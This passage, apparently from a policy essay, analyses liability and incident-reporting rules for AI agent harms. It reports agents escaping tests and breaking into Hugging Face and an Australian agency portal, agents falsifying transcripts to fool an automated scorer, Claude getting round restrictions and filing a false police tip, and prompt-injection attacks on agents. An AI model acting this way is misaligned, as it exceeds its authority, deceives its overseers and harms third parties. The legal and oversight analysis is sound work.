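In the earlier invented case with a 45% chance of malfunction, 35% of attack and 20% of misuse, the claimant would only have to show that a defect was likely. Suppose a malfunction would mean the product was defective, and an attack would have had a 60% chance of relying on a security flaw that made it defective. The chance of a defect is then 45% + (60% × 35%) = 66%. The claimant could win even though nobody can say whether the incident was a malfunction or an attack.

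### When an attacker exploits a defect

Under the directive, a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, and so can a manufacturer's failure to supply necessary security updates. If an outsider exploits the weakness, the outsider's actions do not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Courts may reduce it if the injured person was also at fault, for example by negligently failing to install an update.

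It is less clear when an agent's weakness against prompt injection amounts to a defect. A claimant could argue that a safer design was possible, since some models in Wang and colleagues' replications resisted planted instructions much better than others. That alone would not be enough, because a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one exists. The manufacturer could also argue that no reasonable person expects perfect resistance.

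Manufacturers have another defence if they can prove that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. This would be hard to prove for prompt injection, which researchers have described for years. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so a manufacturer can't rely on the lack of a known fix. The defence might cover an undetectable backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described, although member states can restrict the defence.

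### Losses outside the directive

Only people can claim compensation under the directive, not companies. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, so SaaStr could not have claimed for its database.

Hugging Face could not have relied on the directive over the July 2026 intrusion either, because it is a company. OpenAI might have had a further defence for the unreleased model behind most of the agents, since a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have intensified the European debate about who is responsible when agents cause harm, including during testing. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would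 have made claims based on carelessness easier to prove, including those brought by companies, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

Member states must put the product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and Austria looks certain to be late. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. A person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until Austria passes its law, its courts will have to apply the existing one, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. The injured person may also have a claim against the state for the delay.

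### Garcia and Raine

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts are still deciding how it applies to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide in February 2024 after using the app for months. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed to the technology.

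In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The European directive makes a similar distinction by excluding information from its definition of a product. This distinction works well for age checks but is harder to apply to a chatbot's replies, because the model's design affects every sentence.

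Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and several similar ones, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts.

Misuse is central to *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California court in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that his death resulted, at least in part, from his misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users to seek help in harming themselves or to get around safeguards. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

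OpenAI's terms are weak evidence that this use was unforeseeable, because a company is unlikely to ban something it has never thought of. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If so, OpenAI had signs of danger in Adam's conversations as well as in general. The referrals to help are better evidence for OpenAI because they show that some safeguards worked, but they also raise the question of why the conversations continued. Even if a jury finds the misuse foreseeable, California law allows it to reduce the damages for a user's share of the fault.

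No court had ruled on OpenAI's misuse defence by early 2026, and more lawsuits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate cases against the company on 14 October 2026.

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a plan to help her murder him. If the allegations are true, she meant to harm someone else, so this was also misuse in the narrow sense. ChatGPT could still have been defective if OpenAI should have foreseen such requests and designed it to refuse them.

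### Blaming the AI itself

A company might argue that nobody is responsible because the AI acted by itself. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used the AI from raising this defence. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. The claimant must prove a defect, carelessness or another ground for liability.

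AB 316 makes it less important whether a model was confused or knowingly broke a rule, because neither finding is a defence in itself. The finding could still affect foreseeability. If a developer's own tests had shown that a model ignored restrictions, the developer would struggle to argue that a later breach was unforeseeable. A developer without such warnings may try to revive the barred argument by claiming that no reasonable developer could have predicted what the model did. Courts will have to decide how much of that argument AB 316 permits.

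A bill in Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act, would go further and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The sponsors seem to have incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion in mind. Under such a rule, a finding of malfunction would count against the developer. If a user had ordered the break-in, the developer could argue that the action was intended. A prompt injection would be harder to classify, because the outsider intends the action but the developer and the user don't.

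The bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the proposal a floor and not a ceiling for state law in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). California could therefore keep AB 316 and add to it.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Such liability would expose developers to claims over harm that their users intended, which a rule limited to unintended actions might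 not cover.

### One payment to a stranger

Suppose a customer lets an AI agent pay household bills from a bank account. A software company sells the agent, which runs on another company's model. The agent sends 8,000 euros (or dollars, if the case is American) to a stranger, who disappears with the money. In the same session, it deletes the customer's only copies of some family photographs.

The new European directive would help with the photographs but not with the money, because a purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about money lost by AI agents. California courts likewise don't generally allow strict product liability claims for purely financial losses. The customer would have to rely on payment law or a contract:

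| | European Union: money | European Union: photographs | California: money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse:** an employee of the software company gives the order | The bank, if the payment was unauthorised; otherwise the employee or the company | The company, if weak controls made the agent defective | The employee, and probably the company under its contract |
| **Malfunction:** the agent confuses two accounts and two folders | The company, if it broke its contract | The company, and perhaps the model developer, if the agent was defective | The company, if it broke its contract |
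| **Attack:** an invoice contains planted instructions | The bank, if the payment was unauthorised; otherwise the company, if it had promised better security | The company, and perhaps the model developer, if the agent should have resisted | The bank, if the transfer was unauthorised; otherwise the company, if it had promised better security |

If none of the conditions in a cell holds, the customer bears the loss, just as they would if they had ordered the payment themselves and later regretted it.

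Whether the bank must refund the customer depends largely on whether the payment was "authorised". European banks normally have to refund unauthorised payments promptly, and American federal law also protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. A bank could argue that the customer authorised everything the agent did by giving it access to the account. The customer could reply that the permission covered only household bills. American law makes the bank's argument stronger, because it generally doesn't protect customers against transfers by a person to whom they gave the means of access. Whether that exception applies to a program is unsettled.

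The contract may not help the customer either. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from its AI agent. In the European Union, a company can't use its terms to avoid liability for the lost photographs, because the directive forbids such terms for the damage it covers. To recover the money, the customer would have to show that the term was unfair under ordinary consumer law. In California, a claim for the photographs would also be difficult, because it is not settled whether lost data counts as damaged property.

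Classifying the incident therefore affects the result less than one might expect. A customer in the European Union who can't tell a malfunction from an attack might still recover the cost of the photographs by proving a defect. But the same customer might not recover the money, even after proving beyond doubt that the agent malfunctioned, if the contract left that risk with the customer.

### Sharing the loss between two causes

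Suppose an attacker plants an instruction that makes an agent controlling a boiler overheat the water, and the water scalds a resident. The resident loses 100,000 in medical costs and wages, and a court values the pain and suffering at 200,000. The court finds the attacker, who has vanished, 60% responsible and the manufacturer, whose agent had a security defect, 40% responsible.

Under the European directive, the manufacturer owes the whole 300,000 if national law compensates the pain and suffering in full. In California, a defendant can owe all of the financial loss but generally only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. The manufacturer would therefore owe 100,000 plus 40% of 200,000, or 180,000, and the resident would bear the remaining 120,000.

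If the company that built the agent and the developer of a defective model inside it are both liable, the resident can claim the full award under European law from either. The one that pays can then try to recover part of it from the other. A small software firm may avoid this second claim if the company that used its software waived it in advance. California courts also hold the companies in a product's supply chain jointly liable, so an injured person doesn't need to identify which one made the mistake.

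The court's 60/40 split of the blame is a judgement about responsibility, which depends on what each party knew and could have done. Experiments can't determine the split, because removing the planted instruction and using a more resistant model might each prevent nearly all of the harm, and the two effects would then add up to almost 200%.

### Who should bear an unexplained loss

When the records are gone and nobody can reconstruct what happened, the claimant loses under the usual rule, because the claimant has the burden of proof. This seems unfair if the defendant controlled the records, and courts have made exceptions.

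In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who was hit in the eye by a pellet but could not prove which hunter had fired it. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable when neither could. A court might treat a careless model developer and a careless operator in the same way. The comparison fails if the other suspect is an unknown attacker, because in *Summers* both possible shooters were careless and both were before the court.

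California also shifts part of the burden of proof in design cases. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps claimants who can't explain why a design is bad, but only if they can show that it caused the harm.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from advanced technology, has drafted a state bill that would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would still have to link the harm to a model, but they would not have to prove carelessness, a defect or the absence of human control. Whether the cause was misuse, malfunction or attack would therefore matter much less.

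There are good arguments for making developers pay by default when the cause of an incident is unknown. Developers know more about their models than victims do, and they decide how much to test them. Lawfare points out that the prospect of losing lawsuits can lead companies to adopt safer practices. The Future of Life Institute argues that strict liability would give developers a reason to make models safe before release instead of after a disaster. If victims lose whenever the cause is unknown, a developer can also benefit from keeping poor logs. Making the developer pay by default would remove that incentive, because it would need good logs to recover money from whoever was at fault.

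According to the Institute for Law & AI, the main objection to strict liability is that it would inhibit innovation. The institute replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is sound but incomplete, because developers receive only part of the benefit from their models, and customers and the public get the rest. A developer that pays for all of the harm might therefore withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in 2025, would instead give developers a conditional shield from liability in return for transparency about their models (VentureBeat, 2025).

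Strict liability for developers could also make everyone else less careful. The operator often decides whether an agent can delete files or spend money, and might take less care if the developer always paid. A developer of openly available models can't see how people use them or withdraw dangerous copies. And a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, so the threat of liability would have a limited effect.

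Under the Future of Life Institute's separate product liability bill, developers, distributors and the companies that deploy a model could each have to compensate the victim in full, but would divide the cost among themselves according to their contribution to the harm. Investigators would still need to establish the causes, but the victim would not have to wait for their findings.

The case for strict liability is strongest when an agent harms a stranger. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI over the tests, no control over the agents' permissions and no access to their transcripts. It would be hard to justify leaving such a victim with the loss just because the cause was unclear. The case is weaker when the victim is a business that chose an agent, gave it broad permissions and kept no logs. It then makes more sense to put an unexplained loss on whichever party should have kept the missing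 record. The European directive partly does this by presuming a defect when a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence or leaves out required logging, but only for the people and losses it covers.

In October, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European lawmakers were split over whether to go further by bringing back the withdrawn rules on AI liability. A Green member of the European Parliament rejected the argument from innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison is fair for a defective agent, but it fits less well when an attacker caused the harm by emailing the agent, since outsiders rarely cause chargers to explode.

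## Reporting duties and who makes the official finding

Some laws require an AI incident to be reported within days, but a court may take years to decide who caused it. A developer's duty to report can depend on whether the cause was misuse, malfunction or attack.

### What the rules cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law covers four kinds of incident:

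- *Tampering or theft:* someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authority, and death or injury results.
- *Loss of control:* a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- *Deception:* a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.
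- *Catastrophe:* a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. These include helping someone make a biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline.

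The European rules depend more on the harm. Article 73 of the AI Act covers "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. It applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before the rules for those systems start in December 2027. The voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar list and adds serious cybersecurity breaches.

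Suppose an agent built on a frontier model controls the pressure in a gas network, and an explosion seriously injures one worker:

| What happened | Class | California and New York | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer told the agent to raise the pressure | Misuse | Not reportable | Probably reportable |
| The agent ignored its limits | Malfunction | Reportable if it counts as loss of control | Reportable |
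| An email contained a planted instruction | Attack | Unclear | Reportable |
| An intruder altered the model's weights | Attack | Reportable | Reportable |

California's law doesn't define loss of control, so it's unclear whether a case involving a planted instruction qualifies. Someone could argue that the developer lost control to the attacker, or that the model followed the instruction it was given.

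The cause can also affect whether a disaster must be reported. Under California law, a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage counts as a catastrophe if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, but perhaps not if hackers approved each step. Brief human approvals like those in the Claude Code espionage campaign could therefore affect whether a much more damaging campaign was reportable.

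Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, so only the deception category could plausibly apply. Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their transcripts, but they did so to fool an automated scorer, and whether that counts as subverting the developer's monitoring is debatable. If a stranger had directed the same model to commit the same break-in, OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report under California's law.

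Victims may also have reporting duties. A planned US rule (CIRCIA) would require companies that run critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. The rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Meanwhile, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has added details from ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques, to its reporting form. These details suit attacks better than malfunctions, because a company whose own AI agent deleted its data by mistake has no hacker's techniques to report.

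### Reporting before the cause is known

These deadlines often fall before anyone knows the cause:

| | Deadline | Later corrections |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer may amend its report |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened | As in California |
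| Article 73 | 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The company may file an incomplete report, then a complete one |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

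Anthropic took about two months to withdraw its first explanation of why Claude had attacked real companies. Under any of these rules, an initial report would have contained that mistaken explanation. California lets a developer amend its report but does not clearly require it to. The EU code handles this best because it calls for a first report on what happened and leaves root-cause analysis for later.

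Article 73 also protects the evidence. A company must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later finding about the cause. Neither of the American laws has a similar rule, so a developer could update a model before anyone else had examined it.

The time limits start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI learned of this in August, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Australia's prime minister said the company did not tell him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox. A 72-hour deadline would have passed by that date even if OpenAI had discovered the breach on the last day of August. A 15-day deadline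 might not have, although the breach was almost three months old.

Under New York's wording, the time allowed for reporting starts when a developer has good reason to believe an incident happened, even if nobody has confirmed it. This helps a little, but not if nobody has looked at the logs.

### Ten practices for rogue agents

The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a broader but voluntary approach on 16 October 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations.

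NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which the US government now prefers to "AI". In such an incident, an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Actions resulting from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor therefore count as instructed, according to a footnote.

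The term therefore covers model misbehaviour but not misuse or attack, so an investigator has to rule out both before using it. In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described these incidents more loosely, as significant actions "outside of the user's intent". A prompt injection fits that description, so a company that read only the press release could classify an incident differently from one that read the guidance.

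The ten practices are:

1. *Design technical controls.* Give agents only the access they need, restrict communication between them, and route any internet access through a monitored gateway. Assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.
2. *Prepare the organisation.* Decide how to score severity, run drills, give outsiders a way to report harm, and work with independent auditors.
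3. *Monitor for unexpected activity.*
4. *Test and protect the monitors.*
5. *Collect, keep and analyse evidence.*
6. *Limit and shut down unwanted activity.*
7. *Check and strengthen containment before restarting.*
8. *Coordinate with affected parties.*
9. *Notify the government.*
10. *Share information publicly.*

Under the first practice, the agencies also advise developers to tell agents clearly what the task covers and which rules apply. Clear limits would make it easier for investigators to show that a model knowingly broke a rule, which was hard to do in Anthropic's hacking incidents.

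*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) places evidence collection before shutdown, but that order may not be possible while an agent is still doing damage.

The guidance also calls for senior executives to be briefed on the risks before they take part in decisions to pause or restart a project (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Such a briefing might have changed OpenAI's decision to restart its tests in July. The message board that OpenAI's agents were using would probably have counted as a control incident in June, because the agencies' definition does not require an incident to affect an outsider. The practices would then have called for OpenAI to notify the government two weeks before the break-in.

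Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance asks developers to coordinate with affected parties and accept reports from outsiders, but it is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. A company in Hugging Face's position needs to know how to find out whose agents broke in and get their transcripts. Because the guidance is voluntary advice to developers, it gives the company no right to that information.

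NIST is also working on guidance that could cover more causes. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a report on a May meeting where more than 400 people discussed attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Its list of future work includes collecting evidence and dividing responsibilities more clearly among developers, deployers and users.

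### Claude's false tip to the police

A week before the agencies published their practices, Anthropic disclosed a new group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

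In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The complaint is reasonable, because a false tip can lead detectives to an innocent person, and the police could not easily find out that an AI model had written this one.

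In July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of past cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By September it had scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. People can't read that many, and even a filter that wrongly flagged only one transcript in 10,000 would leave about 48,000 false alarms to check. A search for hacking could also miss the false tip, because filling in a web form looks like ordinary browsing.

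Anthropic's account of the cause changed as the searches continued. In July it blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left a test connected to the internet. In September it still described the connection as a set-up mistake, but also called Claude's actions misaligned. It added that the models had kept to the exercises they were given and had never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. The October cases are harder to blame on the set-up, because Claude had got around restrictions.

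None of the four reporting rules would clearly have required Anthropic to report the false tip. Nobody was hurt, and Haiku is a small model that may fall below California's threshold. The tip could count as an SI control incident, because NIST, NSA and CISA list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example. If an employee had told Claude to send it, that would have been misuse and possibly a crime, but not a control incident.

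### When developers classify their own incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to explain why their own models had misbehaved. This was partly unavoidable because they had the transcripts and could act fastest. But a developer has reasons to prefer some explanations. A mistake in the set-up sounds easier to fix than a model that ignores restrictions, and blaming an attacker shifts responsibility to someone else. Under California's law, a developer may have to report a model that deceived it, but not one that was merely confused. The developer first decides which it was, and outsiders usually can't check that decision because the state exempts the reports from its public records law.

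Developers don't always choose the most flattering explanation. Anthropic, for example, publicly replaced its simulation explanation with a less favourable one. But outsiders can't tell how often a company finds a similar mistake and doesn't disclose it.

Victims also have preferences about how an incident is explained. A company that let its agent delete a database may want to blame the model, and one with weak security may prefer to describe an intruder as unusually skilled.

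Companies that bring in outsiders set the terms themselves, as OpenAI did for METR and Redwood Research. Critics quoted by Johnson ask why developers rely on a few little-known research organisations instead of established cybersecurity firms. Cybersecurity firms have more experience of tracing intruders, though not necessarily of working out why a model chose an action. They would also have a reason to please a developer that paid them.

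Governments can also make public findings, but working quickly can limit what they can show. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft also said AI had not caused its outage.

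Those statements differ in strength. "No evidence of an attack" can mean that investigators checked thoroughly or that they had only just started, while Microsoft ruled out a cause completely. The public couldn't see the logs in either case. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on work to patch security flaws that AI had found. AI therefore contributed to the outage even though no AI system had failed or attacked anything. Simply saying that AI was or wasn't responsible would have hidden this.

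### An accident board for AI

Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in September 2026, arguing that companies have "little incentive to disclose their failures". According to Johnson, the board would have five members, with no more than three from one party, and could order witnesses to testify. It would investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed during the November outages, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

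The usual model for such proposals is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. It normally publishes a preliminary report of the facts within about a month and a finding on the probable cause a year or more later. Reporting in two stages would suit AI incidents because investigators could publish what they know without guessing at a cause. Aircraft manufacturers help with the investigation but don't write the conclusions.

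The air accident board doesn't assign blame, and American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Markey's board wouldn't assign legal fault or liability either. People may speak more openly under such a rule, but a victim would have to prove the case again in court. The rule would be harder to follow for AI incidents, because finding that an operator misused a system by knowingly ignoring a danger comes close to blaming the operator.

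Developers could object that investigators would need to see trade secrets such as weights, prompts and training methods. This is a good reason to limit what a board publishes, but not to deny it access. The air accident board already handles confidential designs, and it is allowed to publish relevant parts of a cockpit transcript but not the recording.

Privacy is a more serious problem when an incident involves a public chatbot, because the logs may contain thousands of people's conversations. A board could start with the sessions connected to the harm and remove names before sharing them. Privacy is less of a concern for the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that prompted these proposals, since those mostly happened in tests.

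Cost may be the hardest objection to answer. Congress gave the air accident board about $140 million for 2024. Johnson reported that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from tests may have happened in the summer of 2026. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models in tests because there is so much data. A board would probably need AI to read the transcripts too, and would have to avoid depending on the model it was investigating.

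A board could not examine thousands of cases closely, so it would have to choose which ones to investigate. Markey's bill would limit investigations to federal systems and critical infrastructure, which would probably leave out the Hugging Face intrusion. It might be better to choose cases by how serious the harm was, or could easily have been, and to pick a few smaller cases at random to check how developers classify the rest.

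A board also needs protection from the government that appoints it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which published a highly critical report on Microsoft's security in 2024, could not compel witnesses. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies. Markey's bill would give members five-year terms and require the Senate to confirm them, but the president would still choose them.
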